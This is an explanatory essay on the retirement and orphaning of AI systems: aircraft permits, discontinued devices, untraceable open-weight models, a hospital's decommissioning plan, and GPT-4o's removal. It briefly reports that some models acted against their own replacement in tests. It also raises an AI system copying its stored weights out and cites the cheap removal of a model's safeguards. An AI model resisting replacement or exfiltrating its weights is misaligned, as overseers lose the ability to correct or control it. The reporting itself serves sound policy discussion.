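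An authority can keep an orphan aircraft in use under tighter conditions by issuing a permit to fly. EASA's *How to move an orphan aircraft from Restricted Certificate of Airworthiness* explains that the owner of an older orphan can exchange its restricted certificate for a permit. The permit depends on approved flight conditions and on a data sheet that records the design of that one aircraft. EASA has to approve any later design change that isn't minor. Airworthiness directives don't automatically apply to these aircraft, so to make one binding, EASA has to revoke the flight conditions and issue new ones that include it.

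EASA allows the exchange because occurrence reports held by the French authority suggest that it creates no safety risk at present. This evidence is modest and mostly covers a few French-built types, but it does suggest that some orphan aircraft can fly safely for years. It also suggests that the ban on new orphans is based more on concern about who would deal with the next fault than on any record of accidents.

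### What the same strictness would cost for AI

If the European rule applied to AI, the hospital would have to switch off its sorter when the product's maker closed. Its nurses would go back to reading all 3,000 messages a week. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours, the work of nearly three full-time nurses. Patients would also be worse off if the nurses read less carefully than the assistant did.

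The rule would also apply to many systems whose developers are still in business. A developer that gives away a model's weights seldom promises to monitor every use of it, so many open-weight models would count as orphaned from the day they were released. Buyers would avoid small suppliers because a supplier's failure could shut down a hospital department overnight, and the largest vendors would gain customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their products.

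There is also a good argument for a ban. Unlike an orphan aircraft, which its owner can leave in the hangar, an orphaned AI system tends to stay in use because it costs nothing to leave running. A ban would force somebody to accept responsibility before the first patient relied on the system, and would discourage vendors and buyers from putting off decisions about maintenance.

A rule for AI could keep the requirement for a responsible organisation but drop the immediate ban. When a vendor disappeared, the operator of a system that could seriously hurt people would have, say, six months to find another company to look after the design or take on the job itself. Until then, the operator could use the system only for tasks it had recently tested. If nobody took responsibility within the six months, the operator would have to withdraw the system. The rule would have to cover existing systems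 too, because a permanent exemption like the AI Act's for older systems would leave out those most likely to lose their vendors. EASA's exemption for old orphan aircraft at least requires that the agency has examined the design, and an old AI system may never have had such an examination.

### Products whose makers withdrew

The Argus II was a retinal implant for people who had lost their sight. A camera in a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processing unit the patient wore, which signaled electrodes in the eye to produce a rough black-and-white image. The implant shows how losing a product's maker affects users who can't simply put the product away, although it was more an electronic device than an AI product.

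Surgeons implanted Second Sight's bionic eye in more than 350 people. The company began phasing it out in 2019 and then nearly ran out of money, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Upgrades and repairs ended. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software* describes two of the patients. Jeroen Perk's processing unit broke, and he had to search online forums for someone with spare parts. Ross Doerr could not have an MRI scan because the scanner's magnetic field might interact dangerously with the implant.

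Nobody knows how many people still have one of the implants. The reporter Mark Harris said on Science Friday that surgeons had removed some of them after the devices failed or disappointed the patient.

Second Sight preserved more of its technology than of its user support. In February 2022, the Foundation Fighting Blindness (2022) reported that the company planned "limited continued support" for Argus II users while it continued testing Orion, a newer implant that connects directly to the brain. Koff (2026) reports in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* that Orion has since changed corporate owners and seemed in August 2026 to be about to do so again. Investors and public funders had a reason to keep a promising new device in development, but only users had a reason to keep the Argus II supported.

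Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, needed a constant connection to AI in the cloud for everything it did, as Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) explains. The robots would therefore stop working when their maker, Embodied, closed. The company announced in December 2024 that an investor had pulled out at the last minute. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reports that Embodied expected the service to end within days, and that refunds, repairs and warranties would end too.

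The servers in fact ran until 30 January 2025, and Embodied used the time to send one last update. It lets a robot connect to OpenMoxie, a program families can run on their own computers. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, this saved features such as daily missions and reading activities, but only for families that installed the update before the shutdown. The *OpenMoxie Release* notice offers no customer support and refers questions to a Reddit group.

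The rescue was possible because the maker still had working servers and could redirect the robots to other ones. While its vendor is still financially sound, a hospital should therefore insist on being able to change the address to which its assistant sends messages. Restoring a product's functions also does not restore the evidence that it is safe. A parent who runs OpenMoxie becomes the operator of an AI system for a small child, and no company is responsible for checking how it behaves.

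### Open-weight models that nobody can recall

Operators that want to avoid Moxie's fate can download a model and keep it, and many do. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of open-weight models from China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb uses them in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

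Download counts don't reliably show which models are running, because a company may download a model and never use it, or download it once and use it for five years. Payment records don't show this either, since Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Lansweeper can count old copies of Windows because its software identifies the computers that run them. No comparable count exists for old AI models, but the habits of Windows users suggest that many are still running.

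The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may not know which model is inside. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, which became public only when an outside developer worked it out. If a researcher discovered that an old model overlooks certain medicines, the model's developer could delete the file from the repository and post a warning, but couldn't reach the copies. Searching for the original file's hash would find exact copies but miss any fine-tuned version.

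Some people would ignore a recall in any case, including anyone who had deliberately removed a model's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' report, removing most of the safeguards from one new Chinese model cost about $4,400. The modified model refused 3 to 6% of harmful requests, compared with about 95% before.

The committees compare Chinese AI models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence suggests that this comparison is too pessimistic. The company had 25 Chinese model families in substantial use. It said that it would need up to six months to replace one of them, which was part of a larger system, but it could switch most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Replacing software is much easier than removing equipment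 from thousands of radio masts. But while a delivery company can accept a replacement that is roughly as good, a hospital would still have three months of testing to do even if it switched models in a day.

The committees care mostly about China, and a model's country of origin does matter for some risks, but copies of a model from Paris or California are just as hard to trace and recall. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, including the committees' proposal for an "AI bill of materials", which would help with both the risks tied to origin and the difficulty of tracing and recalling copies. It would list the models inside a product, so that a hospital could tell whether a warning concerned its sorter.

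New licence terms may leave more systems running without vendor support. The committees found that some new Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A company that has already downloaded an earlier version can keep using it, so one that dislikes the new terms has a reason to stay on the old model while the developer shifts its attention to the new one.

An abandoned open-weight model has one major advantage over an orphaned aircraft or a retired hosted model, because anyone with the weights and enough skill can test it, retrain it and run it on new computers.

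### The operator's options

An operator whose vendor has gone, or is about to go, has five main options, and can combine some of them:

| Option | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated capacity | The vendor keeps a retired hosted model running for one customer | The vendor may no longer look for faults or repair them |
| Third-party maintainer | Another company repairs the serving software, the filter and perhaps the model | It may not know how the developer trained the model or why the design is as it is |
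| Isolation | Outsiders can't easily reach the computers, or use them to reach others | Harmful text can still reach the model |
| Narrower use | The system does only the tasks for which its evidence is still good | Staff have to do the rest |
| Withdrawal | The system can no longer cause harm | The hospital needs another way to do the work |

Paying for dedicated capacity can keep a retired model running, but the vendor may no longer support it. Before paying, the hospital should ask whether the vendor will still fix the serving software, warn it of newly discovered weaknesses and answer support calls at night. If not, the hospital should contract only for the time it needs to test a successor.

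A third party can realistically maintain an open-weight model, but maintaining a hosted one is almost impossible because the vendor doesn't release the weights. The maintenance contract should specify who receives fault reports, how quickly the maintainer must respond and who repeats the safety test after a repair. Several hospitals using the same unsupported system could share one maintainer, which would also let them learn about each other's near misses.

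Isolation works better for a scanner than for a message sorter. The hospital can disconnect the sorter's computers from the internet and let them open connections only to the message queue and the medicines list. This limits what an attacker could steal or damage. But the sorter has to read whatever patients write, so a firewall will not stop a message containing a hidden instruction from reaching the model.

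For narrower use, the hospital could follow the format of EASA's permit to fly. It would record the exact configuration in service, the messages the assistant may sort and the changes staff may make without retesting. For example, the assistant might sort only adults' messages, and only during the day, while a nurse rereads everything it marks "routine".

### A test for choosing among them

The hospital can choose by answering five questions in order:

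1. **Could an attacker use the system to reach patients' records or other equipment?** If so, isolate it immediately. If that is impossible and nobody can close the hole, withdraw it.
2. **Does it pass the safety test on recent messages?** Restrict it to the groups of patients for which it passes. If there are none, withdraw it.
3. **Can nurses take over within an hour?** If they can't, keep a nurse reading every message until they can.
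4. **Who would repair a dangerous fault found tomorrow?** The answer has to be a named person or company that has agreed to do it. If there is no such name, keep the use narrow and start testing a supported replacement.
5. **On what date will this arrangement end?** Without a date, the hospital would be relying on the same hope as the owners of Windows 10 computers who have neither upgraded nor paid for updates.

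A rough calculation shows why the third question matters so much. Suppose 150 urgent messages arrive each week. The assistant normally misses 0.7% of them, about one a week. Nurses working alone miss 2%, or three a week. If a new fault raises the assistant's miss rate to 10%, or 15 a week, and the hospital takes four weeks to notice, the fault will have caused about 56 extra misses, whether or not the system has a vendor.

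A vendor might deliver a tested repair in two weeks, while a hospital without vendor support might need 13 weeks to test and install a replacement. The 11 additional weeks would lead to about 21 more missed messages if nurses take over in the meantime, or about 153 more if the hospital leaves the faulty assistant running because nobody can take its place.

The hospital can use the same figures to decide whether to withdraw an unsupported sorter that still works. Going back to nurses would add about two misses a week, or 101 a year. Keeping the sorter would add about 81 misses for each serious fault, with 56 before anyone notices and 25 while nurses cover the 13 weeks. On these invented numbers, the hospital should keep the sorter unless it expects more than about five such faults every four years. If nurses are as accurate as the assistant, withdrawal adds no misses, and the only reason to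 keep the sorter is that it saves 100 hours of work a week.

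## Taking a system out of service

The hospital can switch off its message sorter in a minute. The next day, about 430 messages will arrive as usual, and nurses who may never have sorted messages will have to find the urgent ones. Other programs may still rely on the sorter's labels, and patients whose urgent messages it marked as routine may not yet know that anything went wrong. The hospital needs to deal with some of these problems months before it switches the sorter off, and with others long afterwards.

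### What the standards ask for

There is little published guidance on taking AI systems out of service. In the playbook for its voluntary AI risk framework, the US standards institute NIST advises organisations to have a policy for withdrawing AI systems. The policy should cover users' concerns, how work will continue, linked systems, data retention, possible investigations and the move to any replacement. Deleting a system abruptly can increase risk because investigators may need it later.

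In a separate entry, NIST lists reasons to switch a system off, such as when it reaches the end of its life or poses risks that the organisation can't reduce in time. It recommends having a backup and preserving material for legal and forensic review. Neither entry explains how to find the linked systems, how long to keep the material or how to tell whether staff can manage without the AI. NIST is now revising the framework.

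The public summary of the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* mentions disposal once, at the end of a list that also includes operation and maintenance.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) sets seven requirements for government agencies that withdraw an AI system. They must plan which parts to shut down or reuse, analyse the effects, tell everyone affected, keep compliance records, disable the system's computing resources, wipe or repurpose them, and write a final report. For AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* adds that agencies must shut down each agent's processes and deal with its memory, tools and logs. None of these requirements covers testing whether staff can still do the work without the system, or looking for harm after the shutdown.

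### From the first search to the final shutdown

The hospital should start by finding everything that uses the sorter. Access logs will list the programs that call it directly, but not indirect uses, such as a booking system that gives "urgent" patients the first free appointments or a manager's spreadsheet that uses last month's urgent messages to plan next month's staffing.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of campaigns to end the use of harmful algorithms, found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into larger processes. When US courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry.

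The hospital then has to restore the procedure that the sorter replaced. It can't reuse the old instructions unchanged, because they predate the children's clinic and ten years of changes in medical guidance. It also has to find the 100 hours of nurses' time that the sorter saved each week.

Nurses can take over in stages. At first, they sort a tenth of patients' messages without seeing the assistant's answers, while the assistant keeps sorting every message in the background. A doctor reads any message the assistant marks urgent and the nurse marks routine. This catches most of the nurses' mistakes while they are learning, though not the ones the assistant also makes. The nurses' share then rises to half, and finally to all the messages.

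After a month without serious problems, the hospital revokes the assistant's access keys, so no forgotten program can call it. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital has to finish all this before the vendor's retirement date.

This gradual handover suits a system that still works. If the hospital is withdrawing the sorter because it is dangerous, nurses have to read every message from the first hour.

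### What to keep and what to delete

Investigators may need to know years later why the sorter marked a message as routine. They can't rerun a hosted model after it retires, so the hospital's records may be the only evidence. But those records also contain patients' private messages, which the hospital shouldn't keep in more places than necessary. It can meet both needs by separating the sorter's decisions from the text:

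| Material | What the hospital does with it |
|---|---|
| Prompt, filter rules, settings, test results and approvals for each release | Keeps them |
| The label on each message, with the time and the snapshot's name | Keeps them, with a message number in place of the text |
| Patients' messages | Leaves the originals in the medical record; deletes copies in logs, test sets and the vendor's account |
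| Notes that the assistant saved about patients | Moves anything an investigation might need to a restricted archive; deletes the rest |

The retention period should allow for late complaints and lawsuits, and may have to be longer than the law's minimum.

Labels that a retired AI system leaves in a hospital's medical records need a warning that a machine produced them. Frimpong (2026) points out in *AI Debris* that an AI system's classifications can stay in an organisation's databases and influence later decisions. A future system trained on the hospital's records could learn the retired system's mistakes as if they were doctors' judgements.

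### Looking for harm afterwards

Switching a system off doesn't correct what it has already done. In most of the cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* where an organisation abandoned an algorithm after using it, the organisation did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions. Employers did not rescreen rejected CVs, for example. There were exceptions. After protests, British exam boards withdrew all the A-level grades an algorithm had assigned and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments.

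The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm until 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, many of the families were still in debt, and government reports showed that compensation had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims.

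The hospital can't reread everything either, because nurses would need 52,000 hours to get through ten years of messages, about 1.6 million in all. It can instead compare the sorter's labels with hospital admissions, and have doctors read messages labelled "routine" from patients who needed emergency care within the following week. If a known fault led to the withdrawal, the doctors should also read all the messages of the affected kind from the period when the fault was present.

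Doctors should also keep labelling random samples, now to check the nurses, for at least the 20 or so weeks it takes to detect a doubling of the miss rate.

### Whether staff can still do the work

Frimpong argues that organisations expect human skills to return once an AI system has gone, even though experienced staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgement. He draws on automation research going back to the 1980s but does not measure the loss of skill himself.

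One of the few direct measurements of skill loss after AI adoption comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. But if skills can fade within three months, a hospital retiring a system after ten years should not assume that its doctors can still work as well without it.

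Staff turnover may matter even more than forgetting. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year, about 11% of those who sorted messages before the assistant arrived will still be there after ten years (0.8¹⁰). Their replacements would be learning to sort messages for the first time.

Before the handover, the hospital can test its nurses by mixing 300 urgent messages that doctors have already labelled with a larger number of routine ones, and asking the nurses to sort them all without help. If the nurses still miss 2% of urgent messages, as they did before the assistant arrived, they should miss about six. If they miss 11 or more, the hospital should train them and test them again with new messages. Nurses with the old miss rate would do that badly only about one time in 25, and the test would detect a rise to 6% about 97% of the time. The hospital can make this comparison only if it measured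 the nurses' miss rate before it switched the assistant on.

It would be safer for nurses to keep practicing the skill while the system is in service. Sorting one day's messages a month by hand would take about 14 hours of work, and the hospital would also have people ready to take over in an emergency.

### The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

People can depend on an AI system in ways that its owner didn't plan for. OpenAI discovered this when it tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where the model had been the default for 451 days.

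| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose access to GPT-4o |
| Within days | After protests, OpenAI restores GPT-4o as an option for paying customers |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the final removal |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, with one exception |
| 3 April 2026 | The exception ends: business, enterprise and education customers lose GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT |

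To support the final removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Only paying customers could choose the model, so the share among them must have been higher.

Two studies examined posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. One of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment, such as treating it as a friend. Some users had named their chatbot and felt that it could not exist on another model.

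Lai also found that about 52% of posts describing the change in terms such as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts with milder language or no complaint about lost choice. The 52% is based on only 31 posts, and the whole sample came from 381 accounts, so these figures can't show how common such views were among ChatGPT's users.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% asked for access to the model, and only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

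Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts. So far, one person has checked only the reasons in a sample of 200, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Many protesters said that newer models had less empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, the later o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated system built on a language model scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10:

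| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the differences in recognising a crisis and avoiding unsafe advice were not. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis during the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o for avoiding unsafe advice. Replacing GPT-4o would therefore have protected some vulnerable users and exposed others to a new risk.

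The study doesn't establish what the protesters had noticed, because GPT-5-mini was smaller than the main GPT-5 and most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2.

### What OpenAI did for the people who relied on it

OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the final removal. OpenAI (2026) says that by then it had used the August feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and their support for creative work. Users could also choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

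OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations stayed available but would continue on newer models, and that custom versions of ChatGPT would automatically move to the closest equivalent model. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations on those plans can turn on some older models for a limited time. Individual subscribers, who were more likely to treat the model as a friend, lost access to GPT-4o seven weeks before business customers did.

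These measures helped people move to another model, but did less for those who were grieving. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities devoted to AI companions, found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships should end. People who ended the relationship themselves had a greater sense of closure, while those who thought a change could be reversed got stuck trying to undo it. OpenAI's reversal in August may have made the retirement in February harder for some users, because it had shown that protest could bring the model back.

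Some users built their own versions of GPT-4o before its removal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Like the families who kept their Moxie robots running, these users may have nobody to check how their version responds in a crisis.

### Keeping the weights and interviewing the model

Anthropic has made some retirements less final. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons for caution about retiring models:

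- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- In tests, some models have acted against their own replacement, which is a safety risk.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic interviews each model about its development and use before retiring it, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. The company does not promise to act on them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers were broadly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then standardised the interviews and published a trial version of a support page for those users.

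Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still choose it in the Claude app, and others can apply to use it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays before publishing them but don't edit them. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

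### Objections to keeping old models

Cost limits how far a vendor can extend this arrangement. Storing weights is cheap, but Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A vendor that releases a model every three months and retires each one after 14 months has about five in service at any time. If it never retired any, it would have 40 after ten years and pay about eight times as much. Access on request, as with Opus 3, may cost less if few people apply, but a hospital couldn't rely on it for daily work without a contract.

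The interviews are also weak evidence about a model's welfare. Anthropic acknowledges that the context and the model's level of trust in the company can bias the answers. A company that trains a model to discuss retirement calmly will also probably get calm answers, whether or not the model has any experiences. Repeating an interview in different words could show whether a stated preference is stable, but not whether the model feels anything. The interviews require few resources, so they may still be worth doing as a precaution.

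The strongest objection to preserving model weights concerns security. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a company discovering after release that its model can help people build biological weapons. Thieves might steal the stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out, so he thinks the company should be free to destroy them and should not have promised to keep them. A reader replied that the company could keep such a model offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date.

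Keeping an offline copy of the model seems a better default than destroying it immediately, since investigators would need the model to understand what had gone wrong. An offline copy is also less exposed than the copies that had been running on the company's servers. But Anthropic's promise to keep its models has no exception for a model that is too dangerous to keep, and it should have one.

Haggstrom also rejects the safety reason. He argues that if a company needs a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, it should not have deployed that system. This is a fair warning against relying on such policies, but a less convincing argument against preserving weights, because the other three reasons don't depend on how a model will react.

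### Results that nobody can repeat

When a hosted model disappears, other researchers can no longer check published findings about it. For example, OpenAI offered developers the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the alias on 17 February 2026 without releasing such a snapshot. The newest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024, so outsiders can't test the later version that many of the protesters were trying to save.

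OpenAI is due to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o mini, from its API in January 2027. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun Keeman and Keeman's comparison in full, or have the same model classify Wu's posts again. If someone suspects that the scripted conversations happened to suit one model, they won't be able to repeat the full comparison with new ones.

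Researchers also need old models to measure progress. If they devise a better test of medical judgement in 2028, they will want to know how models from 2025 perform on it. They can find out only if the company has preserved the weights and lets outsiders use them.

Model retirement also matters to hospitals. If a study of a model's accuracy starts when the model is released, takes six months to carry out and another six to publish, a model with a life of 14 months has only two months left when the results appear. Researchers can keep the study useful for longer by naming the exact model snapshot and publishing their prompts and every answer, so that others can at least score the answers again. For results that people will need to check years later, researchers should include an open-weight model in the study and keep a copy of its weights.
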